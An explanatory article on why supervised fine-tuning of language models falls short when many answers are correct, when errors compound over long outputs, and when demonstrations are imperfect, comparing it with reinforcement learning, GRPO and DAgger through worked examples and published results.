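# The limits of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations: many correct answers, multi-step reasoning, long-horizon constraints and new solutions

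## What supervised fine-tuning trains a model to do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on example answers. A developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of web text, collects prompts with a good answer to each, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce those answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows this initial stage, Lambert (2026) describes SFT as standard practice and as the foundation for later stages.

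Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simple and fairly cheap, but it has limits that follow from what it optimises. These limits have led developers to put increasing effort into reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Predicting one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

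A base model, which has had only its initial training, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris. The SFT examples use special markers to separate the user's message from the assistant's reply, and the model learns what kind of text belongs after the marker that begins the reply.

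SFT keeps the loss function of the initial training and changes the data. Write x for the prompt, y for the reference answer (the one curated answer that the data give for that prompt) and π for the model's probabilities. In the form that Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give in their survey of the field, the loss on one example is

L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

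where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the reference tokens before it. Training lowers the average of this sum over the dataset.

In this example, the prompt is "What is 7 times 8?" and the reference answer is "It is 56". We treat the answer as three tokens and ignore the end marker. The probabilities below are invented, and the losses use natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
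|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 56 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Whole answer | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.216 | 1.53 |

Most of the initial loss comes from "56", so it gets the strongest correction. This is because the model gave it the lowest probability; the formula doesn't account for how important a token is to the answer. If the model had given "56" a high probability and "It" a low one, "It" would have received the largest correction. Since the probabilities at each position add up to one, raising "It" from 0.50 to 0.60 also takes probability away from other openings, including "56" by itself, which would have been a correct and shorter answer.

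The probability of "56" also depends on the words "It is". During training, those words come from the reference answer, even if the model would have written something else. The prompt serves only as context, because developers normally mask its tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write replies rather than predict users' questions.

Adjustments to the model are much smaller in SFT than in initial training. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Lambert reports that the peak learning rate for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in initial training and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. A typical SFT run passes over the examples only once or twice.

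### Why this is imitation learning

Researchers who study decision-making describe a task as a series of states, with an agent choosing an action in each. Text generation fits this description. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. Each action changes the state predictably, by adding that token to the end. Any reward arrives only when the model ends its answer.

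A policy is a rule that gives probabilities to the actions in each state, so a language model is a policy. A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps, and its horizon, H, is the number of steps. When a model works as an agent, running commands or searching the web, the trajectory also contains the results that its tools return. These results become part of the state, but they are not the model's actions.

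In this vocabulary, a reference answer records what a demonstrator (the person or model that wrote it) did in a series of states. In "It is 56", the demonstrator wrote "It" after the question, "is" after the question and "It", and "56" after the question and "It is". *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the SFT loss this way, as an average over pairs of states and correct actions from a fixed dataset. The model learns to choose what the demonstrator chose, which makes SFT a form of imitation learning.

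This is also called behaviour cloning, an older name from robotics and control. An early example was ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that learned to steer a van from a human driver's example. In work on language models, *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) uses the name for the same token-by-token loss, and Yu and colleagues call standard SFT "vanilla behavior cloning". People who trained robots and vehicles by imitation ran into several of the method's problems long before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot.

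### Where the demonstrations come from

At first, people wrote most of the demonstrations. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from roughly 10,000 examples, most of them human-written. Tülu 3, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by stronger models such as GPT-4o. The answers have also grown longer. Lambert puts the early Alpaca dataset at around 10 million tokens, Tülu 3's at about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a collection of reasoning texts, at around 10 billion. Lambert judges that model-written answers have "largely won" for SFT, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems.

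A third source is the model's own filtered output. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model generates several answers to each prompt, a check or a scoring model selects the good ones, and the selected answers become the data for ordinary SFT. Lambert reports that successful versions have generated 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. DeepSeek used the technique midway through the training pipeline for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It took a model near the end of a long RL run, filtered that model's answers into a dataset of about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned on this dataset before a final round of RL.

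The filtered answers can also come from teacher models. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, desktops and websites and works with images. Its developers used RL to train one specialist model per domain, had each specialist carry out tasks, and used a vision-language model to discard the poor trajectories. About 90,000 remained: 37,800 for mobile, 21,000 for desktop, 7,000 for the web and 24,000 for visual tool use. The visual tool use specialist made four passes over its tasks because one did not yield enough correct trajectories. A single model then learned from all four specialists through the standard SFT loss, which trained it to imitate their trajectories just as it would human-written answers, although the behaviour in them came from RL. The model improved in every domain.

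### What SFT does well

SFT is good at teaching conventions, such as where a reply begins, how to format a search engine call so that software can read it, whether to reason before answering, and what tone to take. A modest number of examples can be enough to teach these. Lambert notes that small, focused datasets already give strong results for narrow goals such as conversational style.

Many current developers use SFT as a starting point for further training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short SFT phase that sets the format of responses and tool calls and teaches some initial reasoning habits, followed by large-scale RL that develops the model's abilities. Other developers use SFT more broadly. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), SFT also comes before RL but covers the model's full range of reasoning and agent tasks. Lambert's survey of reasoning models includes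 K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2025, whose developers used SFT alone after the initial training to give it three levels of reasoning effort. SFT can therefore teach more than the format and style of responses, though how much more is disputed.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task, so it does not need a text to copy. The model writes several attempts, called rollouts, and a scoring function grades each one. An update then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. A score computed by an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. For arithmetic, a program can extract the final number and compare it with the known result. For code, a test suite runs the model's program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs.

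Such a check can accept answers that nobody wrote down in advance. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers can use a loop or call itself and pass the same tests either way. OpenAI's guide describes reinforcement fine-tuning as scoring each candidate response with a programmable grader, instead of training on fixed "correct" answers as SFT does.

To turn scores into an update, the training algorithm needs a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. If the scores are r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

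A_i = (r_i − mean of the scores) / standard deviation of the scores

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO makes every token in the first and fourth attempts more likely and every token in the other two less likely. Ignoring the safeguards that keep each update small and the adjustments for length, it minimises −Σ_i A_i log π(y_i | x), where y_i is the model's own i-th attempt. The SFT loss has the same form, with the reference answer in place of the attempt and a weight that is always 1. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would give these four attempts weights of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so it copies the successes and ignores the failures, whereas GRPO also makes the failures less likely.

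With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert points out that without the division, prompts with one rare success lose that extra weight, though they may be the hard ones from which the model has most to learn.

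If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many developers therefore test the starting model first, for example with 16 attempts per problem, and keep only the problems it solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

A related measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If its chance per attempt is 1 percent, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct answer only about 15 percent of the time. RL depends on these occasional successes because it has no other text to reinforce.

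### Two kinds of training signal

SFT gives a dense signal. A reference answer of 2,000 tokens supplies 2,000 targets, one for each position, even if the model could never have produced the answer itself. But all of those targets come from one text. A verifiable reward is sparse. An answer of the same length receives a single number at the end, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token, including any false step before a correct result. However, the reward does not depend on which correct text the model wrote, so "It is 56" and "56" score the same. Learning enough from such a sparse signal takes repetition, and Lambert notes that RL with verifiable rewards can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

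The methods also differ in whose text the model learns from. Training is on-policy when the current model produced the text it trains on, and off-policy when something else did. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* classifies SFT as off-policy and dense, and RL as on-policy and sparse. The paper's proposal, in which a teacher model grades each token of the student's text, is on-policy and dense. The boundary is less clear in practice. Large RL systems generate text and update the model in parallel, so some of the text comes from a slightly older version of the model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning may use the model's own answers, but typically ones it wrote before the training began.

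Training on fixed reference answers creates four difficulties. Many prompts have more than one correct answer, but SFT raises the probability of only the one in the data. A model trained only on correct text can make a mistake early in a long output and then continue badly from it, so errors accumulate. The loss adds up a separate score for each token, although the steps of a solution and the constraints on a long task depend on each other. Finally, SFT trains the model to imitate the demonstrations, which may not contain the best solution.

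## Why one reference answer fails when many answers are correct

How much a single reference answer leaves out depends on the kind of question.

Some tasks have many different answers that would pass a check. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs, programs and winning chess moves as examples. A theorem may have many valid proofs, and a prover needs only one. Essays and advice are harder to score because they are better or worse by degree, and the demonstrator's version is rarely the best possible. Competent people also disagree on some questions, such as whether a borderline paper deserves publication, so one expert may reject an answer that another accepts.

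SFT treats all of these tasks the same way. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes its target on each example as probability 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token, whether that token is a valid alternative or a mistake.

### What the loss measures

Suppose a question has four equally good answers, A, B, C and D, and the demonstrator always gives A. The table compares four possible models, using natural logarithms and treating each answer as a single unit.

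| Model's probabilities | Chance of a correct answer | Loss if the demonstrator always gives A | Average loss if the demonstrator gives all four equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each of A, B, C and D | 100% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.60 on A, 0.40 on a wrong answer | 60% | 0.51 | infinite |
| 0.57 on A, 0.01 on each of B, C and D, 0.40 on a wrong answer | 60% | 0.56 | 3.59 |
| 1.00 on A | 100% | 0 | infinite |

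If the demonstrator always gives A, the model that is never wrong has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, while a model that is wrong 40 percent of the time has a loss of 0.51. A developer who chose the model with the lower loss would pick the worse one.

A model that puts all its probability on A has the lowest possible loss on this question and is always correct, so the example doesn't show that training would end at the worse model. But when a model can't reach that minimum, or has to answer questions that weren't in the data, its loss is an unreliable guide to how often it is right.

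Varied demonstrations help, which is one reason to collect several solutions per prompt. If the demonstrator uses all four answers equally often, the even model has a lower loss than either of the models that make mistakes. Its loss stays below that of the model in the third row as long as A makes up less than about 80 percent of the demonstrations. But even with varied demonstrations, the loss doesn't measure correctness. The model in the last row always answers A, so it is never wrong, yet its loss is infinite because it never gives the other three answers.

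### Assuming a simple demonstrator or a simple rule for correctness

The four-answer example concerns a single question. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what a learner can infer about new questions when each training question comes with one correct answer out of many. It treats the whole answer as a single action. In the simplest version, an unknown reward function r(x, y) equals 1 if y is a correct answer to x and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrator is always correct. The learner sees m demonstrations but no rewards. It succeeds if its accuracy on new questions from the same source is within a small error ε of the demonstrator's.

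No learner can do this without assuming something. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator belongs to a small class of policies, Π. The learner can then use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy in Π that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. This is the same as choosing the policy with the lowest SFT loss. Joshi and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy's error is at most

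6 log(2|Π| / δ) / m

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.6 percent. No learner can improve on this order of error in the worst case, so under this assumption maximum likelihood is as good as any method.

The proof shows that the learned policy approaches the demonstrator's distribution of answers. It measures the difference between them by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all question-answer pairs, where P is the demonstrator's probability for the pair and Q is the learned policy's. For a wrong answer, P is zero, so that answer adds Q to the sum. The learned policy's total probability of being wrong therefore can't exceed the distance, which shrinks as log|Π|/m.

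Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward function belongs to a small class R and that the demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. This requires a simple account of what makes a solution correct, but not a model of how particular people write solutions. The set of possible demonstrators can be far larger than R. For example, if 100 questions have four correct answers each, there are 15 non-empty subsets of correct answers per question. Even counting only demonstrators who choose evenly from one such subset for each question, there are 15¹⁰⁰, or more than 10¹¹⁷, possible demonstrators for a single reward function.

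When the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small class of reward functions is also strictly weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Each policy defines a reward function that counts an answer as correct if the policy ever gives it, so a small class of policies yields a class of reward functions that is no larger. A learner that works for small reward classes therefore works for small policy classes too, but one that works for small policy classes may fail for small reward classes.

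### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

The first counterexample in Joshi and colleagues' work uses only two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. For every question, the strict rule accepts only 0, while the lenient rule accepts both answers. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both rules.

A learner that maximises likelihood over all policies that follow either rule can choose one that answers 0 on every question in the training data and 1 on every other question. The lenient rule permits this policy, which gives the training data probability 1, the highest possible. If there are 100,000 equally common questions and the data contain 1,000 of them, the policy is right at most 1 percent of the time. The same failure can occur with any number of demonstrations if the pool of questions is large enough.

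However, a policy that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood and is always correct. The theorem proves that some maximum-likelihood policy fails, but a learner that prefers simple patterns would probably choose the policy that always answers 0. The example shows that the loss alone can't distinguish between the two policies.

As a remedy, Joshi and colleagues try shrinking the class of policies by keeping only one per rule, the policy that is equally likely to give any answer the rule accepts. This makes the policy class as small as the reward class, but it may no longer contain the demonstrator's actual policy.

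Their second counterexample has a single question. The true rule accepts 101 answers and a false rule accepts 100, with only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that common answer. It has probability 1/100 under the policy for the false rule and 1/101 under the policy for the true rule, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule's policy, which is right 1 percent of the time. More data strengthen this preference. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihoods favour the false rule by about 21,000 to one.

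The two policies do not tie here, so a sensible tie-breaking rule would not prevent the error. The example is limited because neither policy can imitate a demonstrator who repeats one answer. A neural network could learn to repeat that answer and would be correct. Still, the error has the same cause as in the four-answer table. A policy that spreads its probability over more correct answers gives less to the one in the data.

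### Learning without copying the demonstrator

A better learner can choose answers that are acceptable under several rules. In both counterexamples, one answer is acceptable under every rule that fits the data, so a learner that gives it is correct whichever rule is true. When no such answer exists, the learner could choose the one that the largest number of remaining rules accept. Joshi and colleagues show that this majority vote learns, but slowly. It can make up to |R| − 1 mistakes, where |R| is the number of rules, and for some classes it makes nearly |R|/2.

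Their improved algorithm gives each rule a weight, starting at 1. For each question, it proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the answer with the greatest total weight among the rules that accept it.
2. It sees a demonstration, which is correct but may differ from its own answer.
3. It sets the weight of every rule that rejects the demonstration to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the algorithm's own answer.

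Rules that accept both answers keep their weight. The fourth step is unusual because the algorithm gets no feedback on whether its answer was wrong. It increases the weight of the rules under which its answer would have been wrong, so that it is less likely to keep failing under any one of them.

This algorithm makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. In each round, doubling adds the weight of the rules that accept the demonstration but not the algorithm's answer. Setting weights to zero removes at least the weight of the rules that accept the algorithm's answer but not the demonstration. Since the algorithm chose the answer with the most support, each round removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never falls to zero, and it doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight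 is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|. With 1,024 rules, the algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it answers.

To learn from a fixed dataset, the learner runs through the data once, saves its state at each step, and answers each new question using a randomly chosen saved state. Its error is of order log|R|/m. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's 2007 algorithm uses a similar idea, but Joshi and colleagues obtain a faster rate when the demonstrator is always correct.

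The algorithm can't be run on a large model as it stands, because it stores a weight for every rule, and a reward function with a single 32-bit parameter already allows about 4 billion rules. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the method and which reward class to use for a language model. They have shown that the demonstrations contained enough information in cases where maximum likelihood failed to use it.

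### Matching a distribution and being correct

When maximum likelihood succeeds, it does so by reproducing how the demonstrator distributes answers. Joshi and colleagues show that this can be both impossible and unnecessary, using an extreme case in which every answer to every question is correct. A learner can then be perfectly accurate without any data, but to match the demonstrator it would have to know which answer the demonstrator prefers on each question. If there are 2m equally common questions and the learner has m demonstrations, at least half the questions are new to it, and it can only guess the demonstrator's preferences on those.

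Joshi and colleagues argue that for most uses of language models, the real goal is to be correct. A competitor at the International Mathematical Olympiad needs one complete solution, and its wording, spacing and choice of method don't have to follow anyone else's. Even where people disagree, Joshi and colleagues would rather a model give a fuller answer that reflects the uncertainty than reproduce the proportions of opinion in its training data.

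The logarithmic bound applies to a finite list of rules. Hanneke and colleagues find some infinite classes of rules that no learner can learn from demonstrations, though they are easy to learn with other feedback. One of their examples has three answers, 1, 2 and 3, and two kinds of situation. In the first, the correct answers are 1 and either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the second, the correct answers are always 2 and 3.

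A demonstrator who never gives the answer 1 produces a mixture of 2s and 3s in both kinds of situation, so the learner can't tell the situations apart, however many demonstrations it sees. If it answers 1 to a new question, it may always be wrong, and if it answers 2 or 3, it may be wrong about half the time. Seeing the full set of correct answers once would show the learner which situation it is in. So would trying the answer 1 once and learning whether it is correct, which is the kind of information a verifiable reward provides.

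Even when learning from demonstrations is possible, it can take many more examples than learning from full sets of correct answers. Hanneke and colleagues show that if each question has at most ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a target error ε can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, even for classes that a learner could master from about 1/ε full sets. With at most three correct answers and a target error of 1 percent, that means about one million demonstrations instead of one hundred full sets, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This growth occurs in the worst classes, while others of the same complexity, by the paper's measure, need only about 1/ε demonstrations.

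### When the demonstrator is imperfect

For essays and advice, it is unrealistic to assume that every demonstration is the best possible. Joshi and colleagues extend their algorithm to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 and to imperfect demonstrators. The aim is then to do nearly as well as the demonstrator, which can take on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, rather than the 1/ε that are enough when the demonstrator is always correct.

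Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that the penalty is unavoidable for a learner that returns one answer, but disappears if the learner may return two. They explain this with a question that has two possible responses, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct response with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52 percent when ε = 0.01.

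A learner that guesses at random is right 50 percent of the time, two percentage points below the demonstrator. To come within one point, it must learn which response appears slightly more often. Detecting this bias takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, or about 10,000 here. A learner that returns both a and b always includes the correct response and doesn't need to estimate the bias. In general, such a learner still has to learn which responses to include, which takes on the order of 1/ε demonstrations, or about 100 at the same precision.

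Moving from one response to two brings this change in rate. Allowing more than two helps less. If the learner returns k responses and the reward class contains N functions, the number of demonstrations needed is of order

(1/ε) × (log N / log k + log(1/δ))

Going from 2 responses to 16 therefore divides the part that depends on N by four. Even this gain can vanish if one learned policy has to do well under every reward function in the class at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

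These results score the learner by the best of its k responses, as pass@k does. If the learner returns both a and b, someone else must find out which is correct. That is reasonable when a test suite can check a program or a user can choose between drafts. It is less useful to someone who asks for advice because they can't judge the answers themselves. Chakraborty and Ma leave the analysis of imperfect selection to future work. Their learner also chooses its responses jointly, so that each covers possibilities the others miss. It is an open question whether independent samples from one model would achieve the same rates.

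### When people disagree

Disagreement causes a different difficulty, because the set of acceptable answers varies from person to person. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that answers a sequence of T questions when there may be no single rule that fits the acceptable answers. The paper measures how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule in a set of candidates. If the learner sees only one acceptable answer after each question, this excess can grow in proportion to T, even with just three candidate rules. If it also learns whether its own answer was acceptable, the excess grows no faster than about √(T log T). For the same three rules, seeing all the acceptable answers keeps the excess below a constant.

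Hanneke and colleagues adapt the argument to learning from a fixed dataset. To illustrate their result, suppose two thirds of readers accept both answers A and B, and one third accept only C. The readers write the demonstrations, and those who accept both A and B split evenly between them. Each answer then makes up a third of the data.

The data would look the same if the majority accepted A and C, or B and C. A learner that always answers A would fail a third of readers in two of these three cases and two thirds in the other, or 4/9 on average. Someone who knew which answers the readers accept could limit the failures to 1/3. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this gap of 1/9 in every case, with any amount of data. A developer can't tell how many people would accept an answer from how often it appears in the demonstrations, and has to show people answers they did not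 write and ask for their judgement.

### How far the theorems reach real models

The theorems describe worst cases, and language models are already pretrained when fine-tuning begins. In the example with the strict and lenient rules, failure requires a policy that answers 0 on every question it has seen and 1 on every other. A pretrained network that has just learned to answer 0 a thousand times would be unlikely to do this. When several policies fit the demonstrations equally well, pretraining accounts for much of which one the network learns. Joshi and colleagues list the effect of pretraining among their open questions.

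The positive guarantees don't transfer easily to large models either. Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring the size of a model class Π by counting up to 32 bits per parameter, which puts log|Π| in the tens of billions for a model with a billion parameters. With m equal to a million demonstrations, an error bound of order log|Π|/m is far above 1 and guarantees nothing. The success of SFT on large models must therefore have some further explanation, and the obvious candidate is what the model learned in pretraining.

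*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could predict the reference answers before fine-tuning. On mathematical training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the reference tokens an average probability of 0.81. Models averaged about 0.50 on medical reasoning and 0.01 on puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, which were absent from their pretraining data.

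They then replaced the usual loss, −log p, with −p, where p is the probability of the reference token. For a reference token with probability 0.01, the usual loss pushes the token's score upward with a strength of 0.99, and −p with a strength of about 0.01. Training with −p therefore changes the model little where it would have written something else. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. It also includes a version of the usual loss that skips tokens with a probability below 0.2.

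| Model | Before SFT | Usual loss | −p | Usual loss without unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual loss lowered its scores on two of the five benchmarks, AIME24 and AMC23, while both alternatives raised them. The losses performed about equally well on medical reasoning, and the usual loss did better on the unfamiliar puzzles.

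This pattern fits the idea that copying one reference token by token does harm when the model already has good ways to solve a problem. On the puzzles, by contrast, the unlikely tokens contain what the model needs to learn. But an unlikely token in a mathematical solution could be a valid alternative, odd wording or an error, and the experiment doesn't separate these. Li and colleagues point to noise in long reasoning texts as well as the model's prior knowledge. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related risk, that small datasets narrow a model to the few responses it has seen.

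*The Coverage Principle* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument in favour of maximum likelihood. It proves that maximum likelihood can produce a model that gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them, even when the loss is so large that it guarantees nothing about the model. In the counterexample with 100 and 101 answers, the selected policy is right only 1 percent of the time, but 100 independent attempts would include the correct answer about 63 percent of the time. A fine-tuned model that is unreliable on a single attempt may therefore still be a useful starting point for selection or RL.

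There is little direct evidence from tasks without one right answer. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) trained two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on scientific argumentation. Some of the tasks ask for a label, such as whether an author's reply agrees with a reviewer. Others ask the model to write a rebuttal to a reviewer, a summary of several reviews, or an answer that draws on passages from a paper. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote short reasoning texts to go with the known answers. The small models learned from these by SFT and then went through RL with GRPO.

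For the 1-billion-parameter model, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona compared the two stages with and without the written reasoning. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of a text's wording matches a reference, from 0 to 100.

| Training | Rebuttals | Review summaries | Answers from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| SFT with reasoning | 20.54 | 18.40 | 19.62 |
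| SFT without reasoning | 20.36 | 18.17 | 10.08 |
| RL with reasoning | 20.24 | 18.05 | 19.35 |
| RL without reasoning | 22.24 | 17.03 | 13.58 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. With written reasoning, RL slightly lowered the scores on all three text tasks, although RL training left out the task of answering from papers. The largest gain from RL came on a task with one right label, judging whether an author agrees or disagrees with a reviewer, where accuracy rose from 19.5 to 51.5 percent. But on another labelling task, deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, accuracy fell from 65 to 47 percent.

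This result is only weak evidence against the idea that imitation does worst on open-ended tasks, because the evaluation has the same limitation as SFT. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona scored each text by its similarity to one human-written reference, so a convincing rebuttal that took a different line would score badly. Their RL reward for these texts also used ROUGE-L, so RL too pushed the model towards a single reference. A fairer test would have people, or a grader with a rubric, judge the rebuttals on their merits.

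## How errors accumulate over a long output

The theorems on multiple correct answers treat a whole answer as a single choice. But in a long chain of reasoning or an agent's series of tool calls, each step depends on the steps before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has H steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result. The model then succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

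H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% |

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have seen compounding errors as a fundamental limitation of models that predict text token by token. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a minor gain on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

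The formula can be too pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent. A model may correct a mistake, and some mistakes do no harm. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and is 98 percent accurate per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99 percent, which the formula converts to a 50 percent success rate on 69-step tasks, but the model completes 62 percent of them.

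The formula can also be too optimistic, because later steps may be harder than earlier ones, or a long and faulty history may make new mistakes more likely. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting this by predicting success on a full task from success on matched short stages, then comparing the prediction with the observed result. If an agent completes each of five stages 90 percent of the time, and the stages are independent, it should complete the whole task 59 percent of the time. If it completes the task only 40 percent of the time, the "horizon residual" is ln(0.59/0.40), or about 0.39. A residual near zero would suggest that the longer task only gave ordinary errors more chances to occur. A positive residual shows that the full run went worse than predicted, but finding the cause takes further experiments.

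### Exposure bias and the quadratic bound

During SFT, the model continues from reference text, but in use it continues from its own output, a mismatch called exposure bias. Suppose a reference solution calculates that 7 times 8 is 56 and then adds 10. Training teaches the model how to continue from 56. If the model writes 54 instead, it has to continue from text that the data may not contain, and no example shows it how to notice and correct the mistake. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained this way never learns to recover, because training returns it to the correct text after every prediction, however wrong.

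Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for policies that imitate an expert, such as a human driver. Suppose the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, measured in the states that the expert visits, and a bad step costs at most 1. After its first mistake, the clone may be in unfamiliar states and pay the full cost of every remaining step. If first mistakes are about equally likely at each step, the expected extra cost is at most about

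ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

The general bound is H²ε because the mistakes may be concentrated near the start. If each mistake affected only its own step, the bound would be Hε.

A simple copying task shows how quadratic growth can arise. A model has to repeat one of two symbols by copying the previous symbol, and it copies wrongly once in a thousand times. If it always sees the correct previous symbol, it is 99.9 percent accurate. When it copies its own output, one error makes every later symbol wrong until another error reverses it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for the expected number of wrong symbols, which it credits to Kääriäinen.

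| Length | Wrong symbols if each slip affects one symbol | Wrong symbols when the model copies its own output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

Lengthening the output from 10 symbols to 100 multiplies the expected number of errors by more than 80. The growth then slows because, on average, at most half the symbols can be wrong.

### DAgger and the cost of one wrong action

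Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to collect the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

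Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with plain imitation on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. Plain imitation of a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

The same pattern appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert never reached, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger's training data included that position and the expert's way out of it. DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where a classifier used its guess at each letter to help identify the next. It raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. Only one of the classifier's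 inputs, the previous letter, depended on its earlier output, whereas a language model reads everything it has written so far.

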